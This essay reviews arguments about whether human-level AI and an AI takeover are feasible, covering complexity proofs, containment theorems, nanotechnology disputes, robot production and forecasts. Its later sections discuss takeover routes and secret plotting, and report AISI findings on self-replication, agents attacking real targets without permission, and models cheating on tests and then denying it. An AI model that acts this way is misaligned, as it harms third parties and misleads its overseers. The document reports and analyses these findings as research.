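A task can be possible in principle and still take longer than the age of the universe. Complexity theorists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. Almost all theorists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but no one has proved it (this is the P versus NP question), so results that assume it are conditional.

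The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a given list. With 100 choices there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ of them a second could take 40,000 years.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, however. If P and NP differ, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but many instances may still be easy. SAT, for example, is easy when every condition involves only two choices, as in "the party invites Ann or Ben". If Ann stays at home, Ben must come, and his coming may force a decision about a third guest. A program can follow these chains and quickly find out whether they lead to a contradiction. The NP-hardness of SAT therefore doesn't show that a particular SAT problem is hopeless, because it may be one of the easy ones.

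### The theorem that human-like AI is out of reach

The most ambitious use of complexity theory to argue against human-level AI comes from cognitive scientists and computer scientists. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they formally prove that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that such a system is possible in principle, but they dispute the claim that companies will inevitably build one soon through machine learning.

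They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour that a person might show in it. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains those that are human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. Dr Ingenia only has to beat that rate by a margin ε(*n*) that does not shrink too fast as *n* grows, and her method only has to work with non-negligible probability.

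Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that her data contain no errors and come from an unbiased sample. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and she knows that a suitable program exists. They reason that if the problem is intractable even under these easier conditions, the real problem must be at least as hard.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each consisting of a string of *n* bits and a one-bit label, and the examples are guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either an efficient program of at most a given length predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which case holds, and the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable. Roughly speaking, a short rule can produce data that look random to anyone who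 doesn't already know the rule.

Suppose a fast learning method solved Dr Ingenia's problem. Someone could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the bit strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They would test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program did better than chance, they would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. They would quickly get an answer that was very probably right. That would contradict Hirahara's result, so no fast method solves Dr Ingenia's problem.

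Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and will be wrong "in exponentially many situations" however impressive it looks. They call such systems decoys. They also argue that dividing the mind into parts would not help, because a fast way to build the parts and join them would be a fast way to build the whole.

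#### Where the proof changes its subject

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy accepts that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard but denies that this has much to do with people. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly. A method might learn human behaviour very well but fail on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance, and then there would be no contradiction.

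He points out that nothing in the mathematics depends on the data being about people. If the proof worked, one could apply it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, instead of human behaviour, and conclude that no program can feasibly learn to classify them. But a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The same argument would even show that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

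The theorem does show that no fast method can learn every pattern that some efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have long known something similar. But human behaviour isn't an arbitrary pattern. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, has to reflect the rules of chess, and photographs of natural scenes share a good deal of structure.

Someone might try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour is complicated enough after all, since people can do things such as follow a recipe that scrambles a message. Guerzhoy notes that they usually need pen and paper for this, because human working memory is so small. Learning the recipe may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps on the paper, and the task becomes artificial if the data omit them. No learner can predict a message scrambled with a secret random key that it never sees, but that kind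 of failure is little evidence about whether AI can match people.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Of all the possible ways to sort a set of pictures into two categories, half put any given unseen picture in one category and half in the other. Averaged over all of them, every learner therefore does no better than chance on unseen pictures, a result known as a "no free lunch" theorem. Learners succeed in practice because their biases suit the data. The network that learned ImageNet checked for the same small features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. Children also pose a problem for the theorem's wider interpretation, because they come to behave like people partly by learning from examples. Evolution presumably gave them suitable biases. Whether engineers can find equally good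 ones is an open question that the theorem doesn't address.

For the same reason, Guerzhoy rejects the claim that the result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Dr Ingenia has perfect data, which makes her work easier, but her method must also cope with data no human would ever produce, which may make it far harder. Guerzhoy does not claim the opposite of the theorem. He shows only that this proof doesn't rule out machines learning human-like behaviour in a reasonable time, and nobody has proved that they can.

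*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) identifies the same weakness across prominent arguments against language models, which it sorts by the kind of limit they invoke, such as uncomputability, intractability or unlearnability. It finds that even the arguments that can be stated mathematically are far from provable, usually because cognitive scientists have not described the task precisely enough or because a theorem about the worst case does not settle the average case.

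The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. Modern encryption depends on problems that seem to be hard for nearly every key, and as far as anyone knows, being cleverer would not let an attacker solve them. Such average-case hardness would limit even a superintelligence. But nobody has shown anything similar for human behaviour, which is the problem with the Ingenia theorem.

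*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) overstates the theorem when it says that re-creating human-level cognition is mathematically impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues say that it is possible in principle but infeasible. The 2026 paper also warns that people who dwell on how differently machines think may underestimate what the machines can do. That warning matters more for the takeover debate than the details of the proof. Chess programs can beat any human player without playing like a human. Even if van Rooij and colleagues were right that AI will never behave as people do, an AI that behaves quite differently could still outdo people at the things that bring power.

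### Whether a program will do harm

Other theorists have looked for limits on people's control over machines rather than on the machines themselves. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their paper in 2021.

Their argument builds on Turing's halting problem, which is to find a procedure that can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, one could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes another program's text as input and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text. Contrary runs forever if the procedure predicts that the program would stop, and stops if it predicts that the program would run forever.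 If Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The procedure is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues replace stopping with harm. Suppose that a procedure Harm(*R*, *D*) could decide whether any program *R*, given any input *D*, will harm people. Take any Turing machine *T* with any input *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that does two things in order:

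1. run *T* on *I*, which harms nobody because the simulated machine is cut off from the world;
2. carry out an instruction that harms people.

The program reaches the harmful instruction only if *T* stops. Harm would therefore return "yes" for HaltHarm exactly when *T* stops on *I*, which would solve the halting problem. No program can solve that problem, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate every Turing machine, receives the state of the world as its input and can take at least one harmful action. They call the machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in every other case. The strategy would have to predict correctly every time whether the machine would cause harm, so they conclude that nobody can compute such a strategy.

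The theorem is correct, but it excludes less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proving things about any particular program. Anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. A program with no loops, or only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, always stops. Engineers can also write a program together with a proof that it meets its specification, which is far easier than judging an arbitrary program.

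Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard such questions are with the "busy beaver", the Turing machine that leaves the most marks on its tape among those that have a given number of states and eventually stop. No procedure can identify busy beavers in general, but people have since proved which machine with five working states is the busy beaver. When the paper was written, the best known five-state machine made 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that no five-state machine that stops makes more marks. The problem is enormously harder with six states, for which the record in 2016 already exceeded 10^18,267 marks.

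The definition of containment is also unusually strict, since it requires the control strategy to let through everything harmless. The theorem allows a cautious checker that answers "harmless", "harmful" or "don't know" and blocks every program it can't clear. Such a checker would also block many harmless programs, and whether any useful AI would pass it is a question for engineers.

Alfonseca and colleagues think none would. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, while a superintelligence would have powerful sensors and work on problems like epidemics and climate change. That may well be true of today's methods, but it is a judgement about engineering and not part of the theorem. People can still use a general-purpose programming language to write simple programs whose behaviour can be proved.

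Another gap between the theorem and practice is that real computers have finite memory. A computer with *M* bits of memory and no outside input can be in at most 2^*M* states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state, and it will then loop forever. Its halting problem is therefore solvable in principle, but this loophole in the theorem does not make the task any easier in practice, since for eight gigabytes of memory the number of states has about 20 billion digits.

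The proof assumes that harmful actions can be identified, which may be the hardest part of predicting harm in practice. HaltHarm contains a single instruction labelled as harmful, which a guard could refuse to carry out. An actual AI system would do harm through ordinary actions, such as sending a message or ordering a chemical, and whether these do harm depends on how people respond and what else happens. Nobody has a precise definition of harm, or a model of the world good enough to apply it.

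Alfonseca and colleagues add a wider result from 1953 by the mathematician Henry Rice. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. They infer that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. But examiners don't need a universal test of intelligence to notice that a machine has solved a problem that no mathematician had been able to solve.

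*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) surveys many such theorems, including those on containing, interrupting, predicting and explaining AI systems. Its table shows how much some of them depend on definitions. For example, the result that AI cannot be fully explained treats an explanation as a proof, though people accept much less from one another. The results show anyone planning a universal safety checker that the plan will fail, but they do not determine how safe a given system can be with particular precautions.

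### The theory that deep learning overturned

Around 2010, Misha Belkin and his colleagues believed in a barrier based on learning theory, but it failed within a few years. He recalled that radically new methods could just as well have taken 100 or even 1,000 years. He did not name the theorems behind this mistaken belief, but the standard ones of the time concern generalisation, the ability to do well on new examples after training on old ones.

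Suppose that a learner chooses among *N* possible rules after seeing *n* random examples. A rule may do better on those examples than it deserves, by luck. For any single rule, the probability that its error rate on the examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the *N* rules is at most *N* times as large. If one wants that to be no more than δ, the margin has to be

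ε = √[(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

With few rules and many examples, the margin between performance in training and performance later is small, so good performance in training guarantees good performance later. With too many rules, one will probably fit the examples by accident.

The network that learned ImageNet in 2012 had about 60 million adjustable numbers, called weights, and 1.2 million training pictures. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, there are 2^(32 × 60,000,000) possible rules, and ln *N* is about 1.3 × 10⁹. The formula then gives a margin of about 24, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The network's designers would have needed about 67 billion pictures to reduce the margin to 0.1, some 55,000 times as many as they had. Yet the network's five best guesses included the right label for more than four in five new photographs.

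Theorists usually worked with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a subtler measure than the number of rules. It is the size of the largest set of examples that a class of rules can fit however the examples are labelled. For large neural networks it led to much the same conclusion, because it grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

The mathematics was correct, but the formula only gives a guarantee, and theorists came to treat the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure. Separate theorems did show that some learning must fail without enough examples, but these were worst-case results too. They prove that for every learner there is some set of data on which it will fail without enough examples, but photographs are not that set.

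The bounds also covered every rule that a network could represent, including absurd ones that training on real data would never select. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, which showed that they could memorise anything. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did well on new pictures. A bound that depends only on what a network could represent is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the networks did well on new pictures only with the true labels.

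Complexity theory had discouraged people in a similar way. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding weights that fit a set of examples is NP-hard even for a network of three artificial neurons. In practice, engineers start with random weights and repeatedly adjust them a little to reduce the errors, and this usually works for large networks and natural data. That doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the hardest sets of examples.

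Belkin doubted that the episode taught anything for the future beyond general humility. He had already helped to revise the theory. Textbooks used to warn that a model with too many weights would memorise its examples and do badly on new ones. In 2018 he and his colleagues showed that error on new examples often does rise until the model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, but then falls again as the model grows further. Theorists have since explained this in some simple models.

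## Whether a possible takeover is a practicable one

Many physically possible things never happen because they take too long, cost too much or give other people time to stop them. The lack of a known barrier to machines that surpass people therefore doesn't make a takeover likely. Specialists can often check one step of a takeover plan, but not the whole plan. The best-documented dispute of this kind is about molecular nanotechnology, because researchers have tried to build things atom by atom.

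### The first step towards a nanofactory

Yudkowsky has long used nanotechnology to illustrate what a superintelligence could do. In the version he published in 2022, an AI gets unwitting people to make simple molecular machinery. This builds stronger machinery, and eventually microscopic robots that copy themselves, spread across the planet and kill everyone at the same moment. He called the robots "diamondoid bacteria" and described the story as a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would do at least as well.

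titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, compared this story with actual research. The author, who writes on forums under that name, is a computational physicist who simulates matter at the scale of atoms, but not a specialist in this kind of nanotechnology.

The engineer Eric Drexler described molecular factories in a 1991 thesis. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out to build one with the Nanofactory Collaboration. Their machine, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, would turn simple feedstock such as natural gas into diamond-like products with every atom in its place. They planned first to position atoms by mechanical force, then to build complex structures, then to build many at once, and finally to make a factory that could make another. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

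The simplest task was to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and take the tool away. A tool this small cannot grip by friction, so it has to bond chemically to its load and then break the bond. In the group's simulations, attaching the pair to the surface was easy because it released about 3 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single atoms). Pulling the tool back took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply. But the pair tended to come away with the tool, since that took less energy than leaving the pair on the surface. A germanium-tipped tool failed in four out of five simulated attempts, and a silicon-tipped one failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation, which titotal found odd.

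The experiments failed for a different reason. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticised the idea in 2004, warning that getting a microscope tip that can position single molecules reliably takes a lot of time and patience. He then joined the project. In ten months on diamond, his team got only a few blurred images of the surface. Whenever the tip lost its shape, they had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Without sharp images, nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team turned to silicon and operated a tiny switch by mechanical force, but the collaboration never placed any carbon atoms on diamond.

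According to titotal, a theorist can easily miss a practical problem like this, and someone outside the speciality has almost no chance of predicting it. Moriarty, who had spent years working with such tips, predicted this kind of problem. Nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the present rate of research, titotal guessed, if they were possible at all. Moriarty said that people were "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario.

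### Research by a million superintelligences

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then at OpenAI, replied that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years, not how fast human research moves. He thought a million superintelligences would probably exist by 2030.

Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed more about what was practicable than about what was possible in principle. Kokotajlo gave a 95 per cent chance that some arrangement of atoms would work as a general-purpose nanofactory. titotal was more than 95 per cent confident that self-copying machinery more impressive than bacteria could exist, but had no idea how much more impressive. They did disagree about whether machinery made of diamond-like material was possible. Kokotajlo put the chance at 80 per cent, and titotal put it at 10 per cent at most.

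Kokotajlo and titotal both expected a million superintelligences to have plenty of clever ideas, but titotal thought that the need for experiments would hold them back. Experiments done by people in laboratories would go at a human pace, and to do without people, the AIs would first need people to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that people could carry out the AIs' instructions, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two if the AIs had an obedient nation to build it. AIs that command an obedient nation, however, have already largely taken over. Nanotechnology might increase their power, but it would not explain how they got it. Similarly, titotal asked why AIs with that much control over people would need nanotechnology.

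Kokotajlo put the chance of a very powerful nanofactory of some kind at about 50 per cent. He admitted that he had made the number up, and thought titotal was doing the same. Moriarty's experience is good evidence of how hard it is to work on diamond, but it comes from a small team with little money. Nobody has experience of research by a million superintelligences, so neither the physicists nor Kokotajlo had special knowledge on that question.

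### Other ways to sink the ship

Commenters on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, LessWrong's copy of the essay, argued about how much it would matter if this one route did not work. One imagined a passenger who keeps saying that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The passenger may still be right, but listeners should trust the prediction a little less. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's claim was more like a warning about a saboteur, who might blow up the boilers or do something else. But if ten examples, picked as the clearest, all turned out not to work, people would surely worry less about the saboteur, so one failure should reduce the worry at least slightly.

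How much it should count depends on how much of the danger came from that route. If there are *n* independent routes, and route *i* would succeed with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

With ten routes at 5 per cent each, *P* is 40 per cent, and closing one route lowers it only to 37. If one route had a 30 per cent chance and the other nine had 5 per cent each, closing that route would lower *P* from 56 per cent to 37. These figures assume that the routes are independent, but real routes are not. If nanotechnology fails because experiments are slow, other plans that need new inventions become less likely to work too, but plans that rely on existing technology do not.

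In the discussion under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one reader argued that nanotechnology is essential to the story in which everyone dies without warning. Without it, an AI that killed everyone would need another way to maintain its computers and the supply chains behind them. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky often says his case does not depend on nanotechnology. Both can be right, since AI could be dangerous without nanotechnology but would find it much harder to strike without visible preparation. Someone who accepts titotal's argument therefore has a reason to expect more warning, but not necessarily safety. Yudkowsky later said that he had mostly stopped using the word "diamondoid" because it made people panic about the lack of a known way to build diamond structures.

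### Planning with limited computing power

In an earlier essay, titotal used computational physics to argue that no AI could work out such a plan entirely in advance. Physicists know the equation that governs electrons in a material, but they usually cannot solve it exactly. A full description of the electrons needs a value for every combination of their positions. If each of *N* electrons can be at *K* points along each of three dimensions, there are *K*^(3*N*) combinations. For the 28 electrons in the basic unit of table salt, with only 10 points along each dimension, that is 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

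Physicists therefore use approximations. Computing time grows as *N*³ for a common one and as *N*⁴ for a more accurate one. In titotal's example, a supercomputer takes a minute to treat 100 electrons by the faster method and 100 minutes by the more accurate one. For 10,000 electrons, the two methods would take about two years and 19,000 years. Even the more accurate method was off by 8 per cent for a basic electrical property of diamond.

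An AI that cannot calculate what it needs to know has to run experiments, and each experiment gives people another chance to notice. An AI plotting in secret would also have less computing power available, because its owners would probably replace a model that used half its capacity on something else. On these grounds titotal was more than 99 per cent sure that at least one step of Yudkowsky's plan could not work within the first few tries. Takeover by other means might still be feasible, and titotal suggested watching for suspicious experiments as a safety measure.

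Some readers cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The underlying equations are just as intractable there, but AlphaFold far outperformed earlier methods by learning from known structures, which shows that intractable equations don't always prevent useful predictions. One participant, who ran a company trying to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, replied that AI had advanced most where it had huge amounts of data, and that this field had very little. He expected the research to take years and thought nobody could plausibly do it in secret. His business gave him a strong reason to be optimistic, so his doubts deserve some weight.

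Another reader asked whether 10,000 of the smartest engineers could manage it if they had a billion years to think but could run almost no experiments, and guessed that the chance was 40 per cent. The company's founder compared this with giving them a billion years to guess how many fingers he was holding up behind his back. The comparison fits facts that nobody has measured, but it doesn't show how many such facts a designer would need, and the two disagreed about that.

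Another reply drew on computer security, where defenders have to assume that attackers will look for whatever they have overlooked. Provably secure ciphers have failed in practice because the proofs left something out. Likewise, showing that a plan is intractable under certain assumptions may only mean that an AI would have to find a way around them. In response, titotal imagined someone who claims that an AI could kill everyone with a burst of gamma rays and, when a critic refutes the idea, says that the AI would think of something else. The claim that an AI could kill everyone cannot be refuted if no failed plan ever counts against it.

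The two sides were answering different questions. The designer of a bank vault should assume that burglars are cleverer than the designer, but an insurer setting the premium must estimate how often burglars succeed. The security argument is a good reason to guard against unknown routes to takeover, but it doesn't establish how likely it is that one exists. The calculation by titotal doesn't either, because it covers only one elaborate plan.

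### Power stations, factories and robots

AI developers also depend on things that take years to build. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had written essays in which he expected human-level AI within a few years and rapid self-improvement after that. In June 2024, Douglas Natelson, who studies the physics of very small structures, objected in *Artificial intelligence, extrapolation, and physical constraints* (Natelson, 2024) that Aschenbrenner extended exponential trends and seemed to assume that the necessary chips and electricity would be available. A gigawatt power station takes years to site and build. The chip maker TSMC was highly motivated to finish its new factories in Arizona, yet the first had taken three years so far, and the second was likely to be delayed until 2028.

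He began by warning that the "arrogant physicist" who pronounces on a distant subject as if its specialists were clueless was an overplayed figure, and he invited readers to dismiss his views. Readers can do so selectively. His point about construction times does not depend on his authority, because those times are public, and neither a physicist nor an AI researcher is the best person to ask about them. He was guessing when he doubted that human-level AI was two years away. Researchers still disagree about whether such AI exists, so nobody can yet say clearly whether he was right.

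Natelson also wondered whether the current design was the best route to human-level AI, because AI systems use so much more power than a brain. A commenter replied that an inefficient system may still be good enough to be dangerous. Slow construction delays such a system but does not prevent it. Natelson thought AI could be enormously disruptive, and was sure that a company or state would use a half-finished system if it saw a commanding advantage in it.

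*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate in *Asterisk* magazine between Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the cost study that Karnofsky used and now works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep its machines running and increase their number after every human had died. An AI would need this to kill everyone and survive, but it could take over much earlier if it kept people working for it.

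Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, gives a median estimate of 50 years, and sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world have repeatedly taken longer than he expected. Six years earlier he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well but still are not everywhere. Humanoid robots exist, but he thinks their hands are far inferior to human hands. They also wear out and cost a lot to repair, whereas a human body can work for decades. Once there is a good prototype, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion affordable robots.

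Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies, so better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. She asked whether Lee would extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year. If production started at 10,000 robots a year, about the number Cotra supposed factories make now, ten years of doubling would yield roughly 10 million robots. Reaching Lee's lower figure of 100 million would take more than 13 years, even if no robots wore out. To reach it in ten years, production would have to grow about 2.6-fold every year. Cotra's forecast therefore requires growth faster than doubling each year, fewer robots than Lee thinks necessary, or a different route. She has one in mind, in which superintelligent systems direct biological research and develop tiny self-copying machines, but that route raises the same questions that Kokotajlo and titotal could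 not settle.

They also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. Lee suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on such work because automating it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could relearn the rest by trial and error. Lee admitted he did not know the industry well enough to have a strong view. An engineer who has run a chip factory could judge this much better than either of them.

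Lee and Cotra disagreed less about a weaker milestone, in which AI makes all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the remaining manual work. Lee thought this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would still require tens of millions of people, because mines, forests and telephone lines are scattered across the world. Cotra suggested that a few thousand might eventually be enough. The number matters a great deal for takeover because an AI that needs only a few hundred or a few thousand helpers might be able to coerce or recruit them.

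### What evaluators have measured

Researchers can now test some of the abilities a takeover would require. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has evaluated leading AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes tests of self-replication, a system's ability to set up working copies of itself on other computers. On 11 tasks from AISI's *RepliBench*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. Models were better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at the later ones, such as keeping a copy running.

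The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and AISI judged that the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A real attempt would have to get through every stage without anyone noticing. If a system had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time, though it would do better if it could keep trying.

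A model that can do something won't necessarily do it unasked. The UK's AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for models that reasoned about deliberately underperforming and found none, although some models could underperform when told to. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, no model in the tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

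That was no longer true eight months later, in August 2026, when AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet without permission. According to figures quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), this happened in 10 of 122 runs and involved 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8 per cent rate comes from one test in which the agents had internet access and a security challenge to solve, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The agents overstepped the limits of an assigned task, which is evidence about their obedience but not about any wish for lasting power.

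AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that staff then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how to design them. By 1 October staff could resume most of the work. In late September AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

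Test scores can be too high or too low. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each and caught all five cheating. When asked afterwards, the models identified their own wrongdoing less than half the time. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, although a forbidden shortcut may reveal a different skill. More capable models were not more likely to cheat, which AISI took as a sign that training matters more than ability. Scores can also be too low, since AISI found that the usual caps on an agent's computing power affect how capable it appears.

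These tests cover what AI can do on computers. Nobody has comparable figures for the factories, mines and repair work on which Lee bases his doubts. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain that produces and powers AI, count the people it still needs and track that number over time. She guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions.

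## How well experts have predicted the pace of AI

Lee and Cotra's forecasts about robots will take ten years or more to check, but many older forecasts about AI can be checked now. They are a test of Aaronson's claim that neither he nor anyone else had a sound way to say when human-level AI would arrive. His own guess of centuries or millennia now looks badly wrong. Other people's accuracy has depended heavily on the kind of question.

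### Twenty years away, whatever the year

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a database of such predictions made since 1950, collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, most often 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala reported that the dates given by experts and non-experts were indistinguishable, and that recent predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed.

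The constant distance is a bad sign, because someone who says in 1990 that AI is twenty years away should say in 2000 that it is ten years away, unless progress has been slower than they expected. If people keep saying twenty, the number probably has little to do with evidence about AI. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 review of AI forecasts, Alexander describes the same habit as Platt's Law, under which AI is always about thirty years off. A forecast of thirty years is soon enough to interest an audience, and the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check it.

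In 2016, however, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, pointed out that the published data behind the comparison between experts and non-experts did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there was an error. They had apparently misread a column about how each person had arrived at a forecast. AI Impacts then sorted the forecasts by occupation. People who worked directly on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, and most outsiders expected it later still. The experts may have known more, but there could also be a selection effect, since people who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it. The clustering of forecasts at 15 to 25 years did not depend on the misread column.

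A collection of published forecasts also leaves out everyone who never published one, a problem that polls avoid. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe several early polls. In one from 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Experts have not always been too optimistic about AI. In a poll at a 2006 conference, 41 per cent of 123 participants thought it would take more than fifty years for machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought it would never happen.

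In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about 549 people when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Fisher and Severini pointed out that most of the replies came from the pollsters' own conferences. This matters less for the dates than one might expect, because the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI authors gave a median 50 per cent date of 2050, only ten years later than the full group. These answers came before most of the advances in deep learning, so they are now only of historical interest.

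### Asking about tasks and asking about jobs

Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts. The first two went to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and the later two to people who had published at five conferences or in a journal. The newest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Field's survey had far fewer respondents, 111, but a similar response rate.

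The researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some were asked about every occupation instead. Both groups were asked to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The table shows the date by which the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | All tasks | All jobs | Gap |
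|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | about 740 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These answers are inconsistent. A job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates ought to be close. Grace, Stewart and colleagues, who report the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), say they do not know what causes the gap. They suggest that the jobs question may make people think of physical work, or of whether employers will adopt the machines. The jobs question also came after questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and thinking about a real job may make automation seem harder. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science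 would continue without major disruption.

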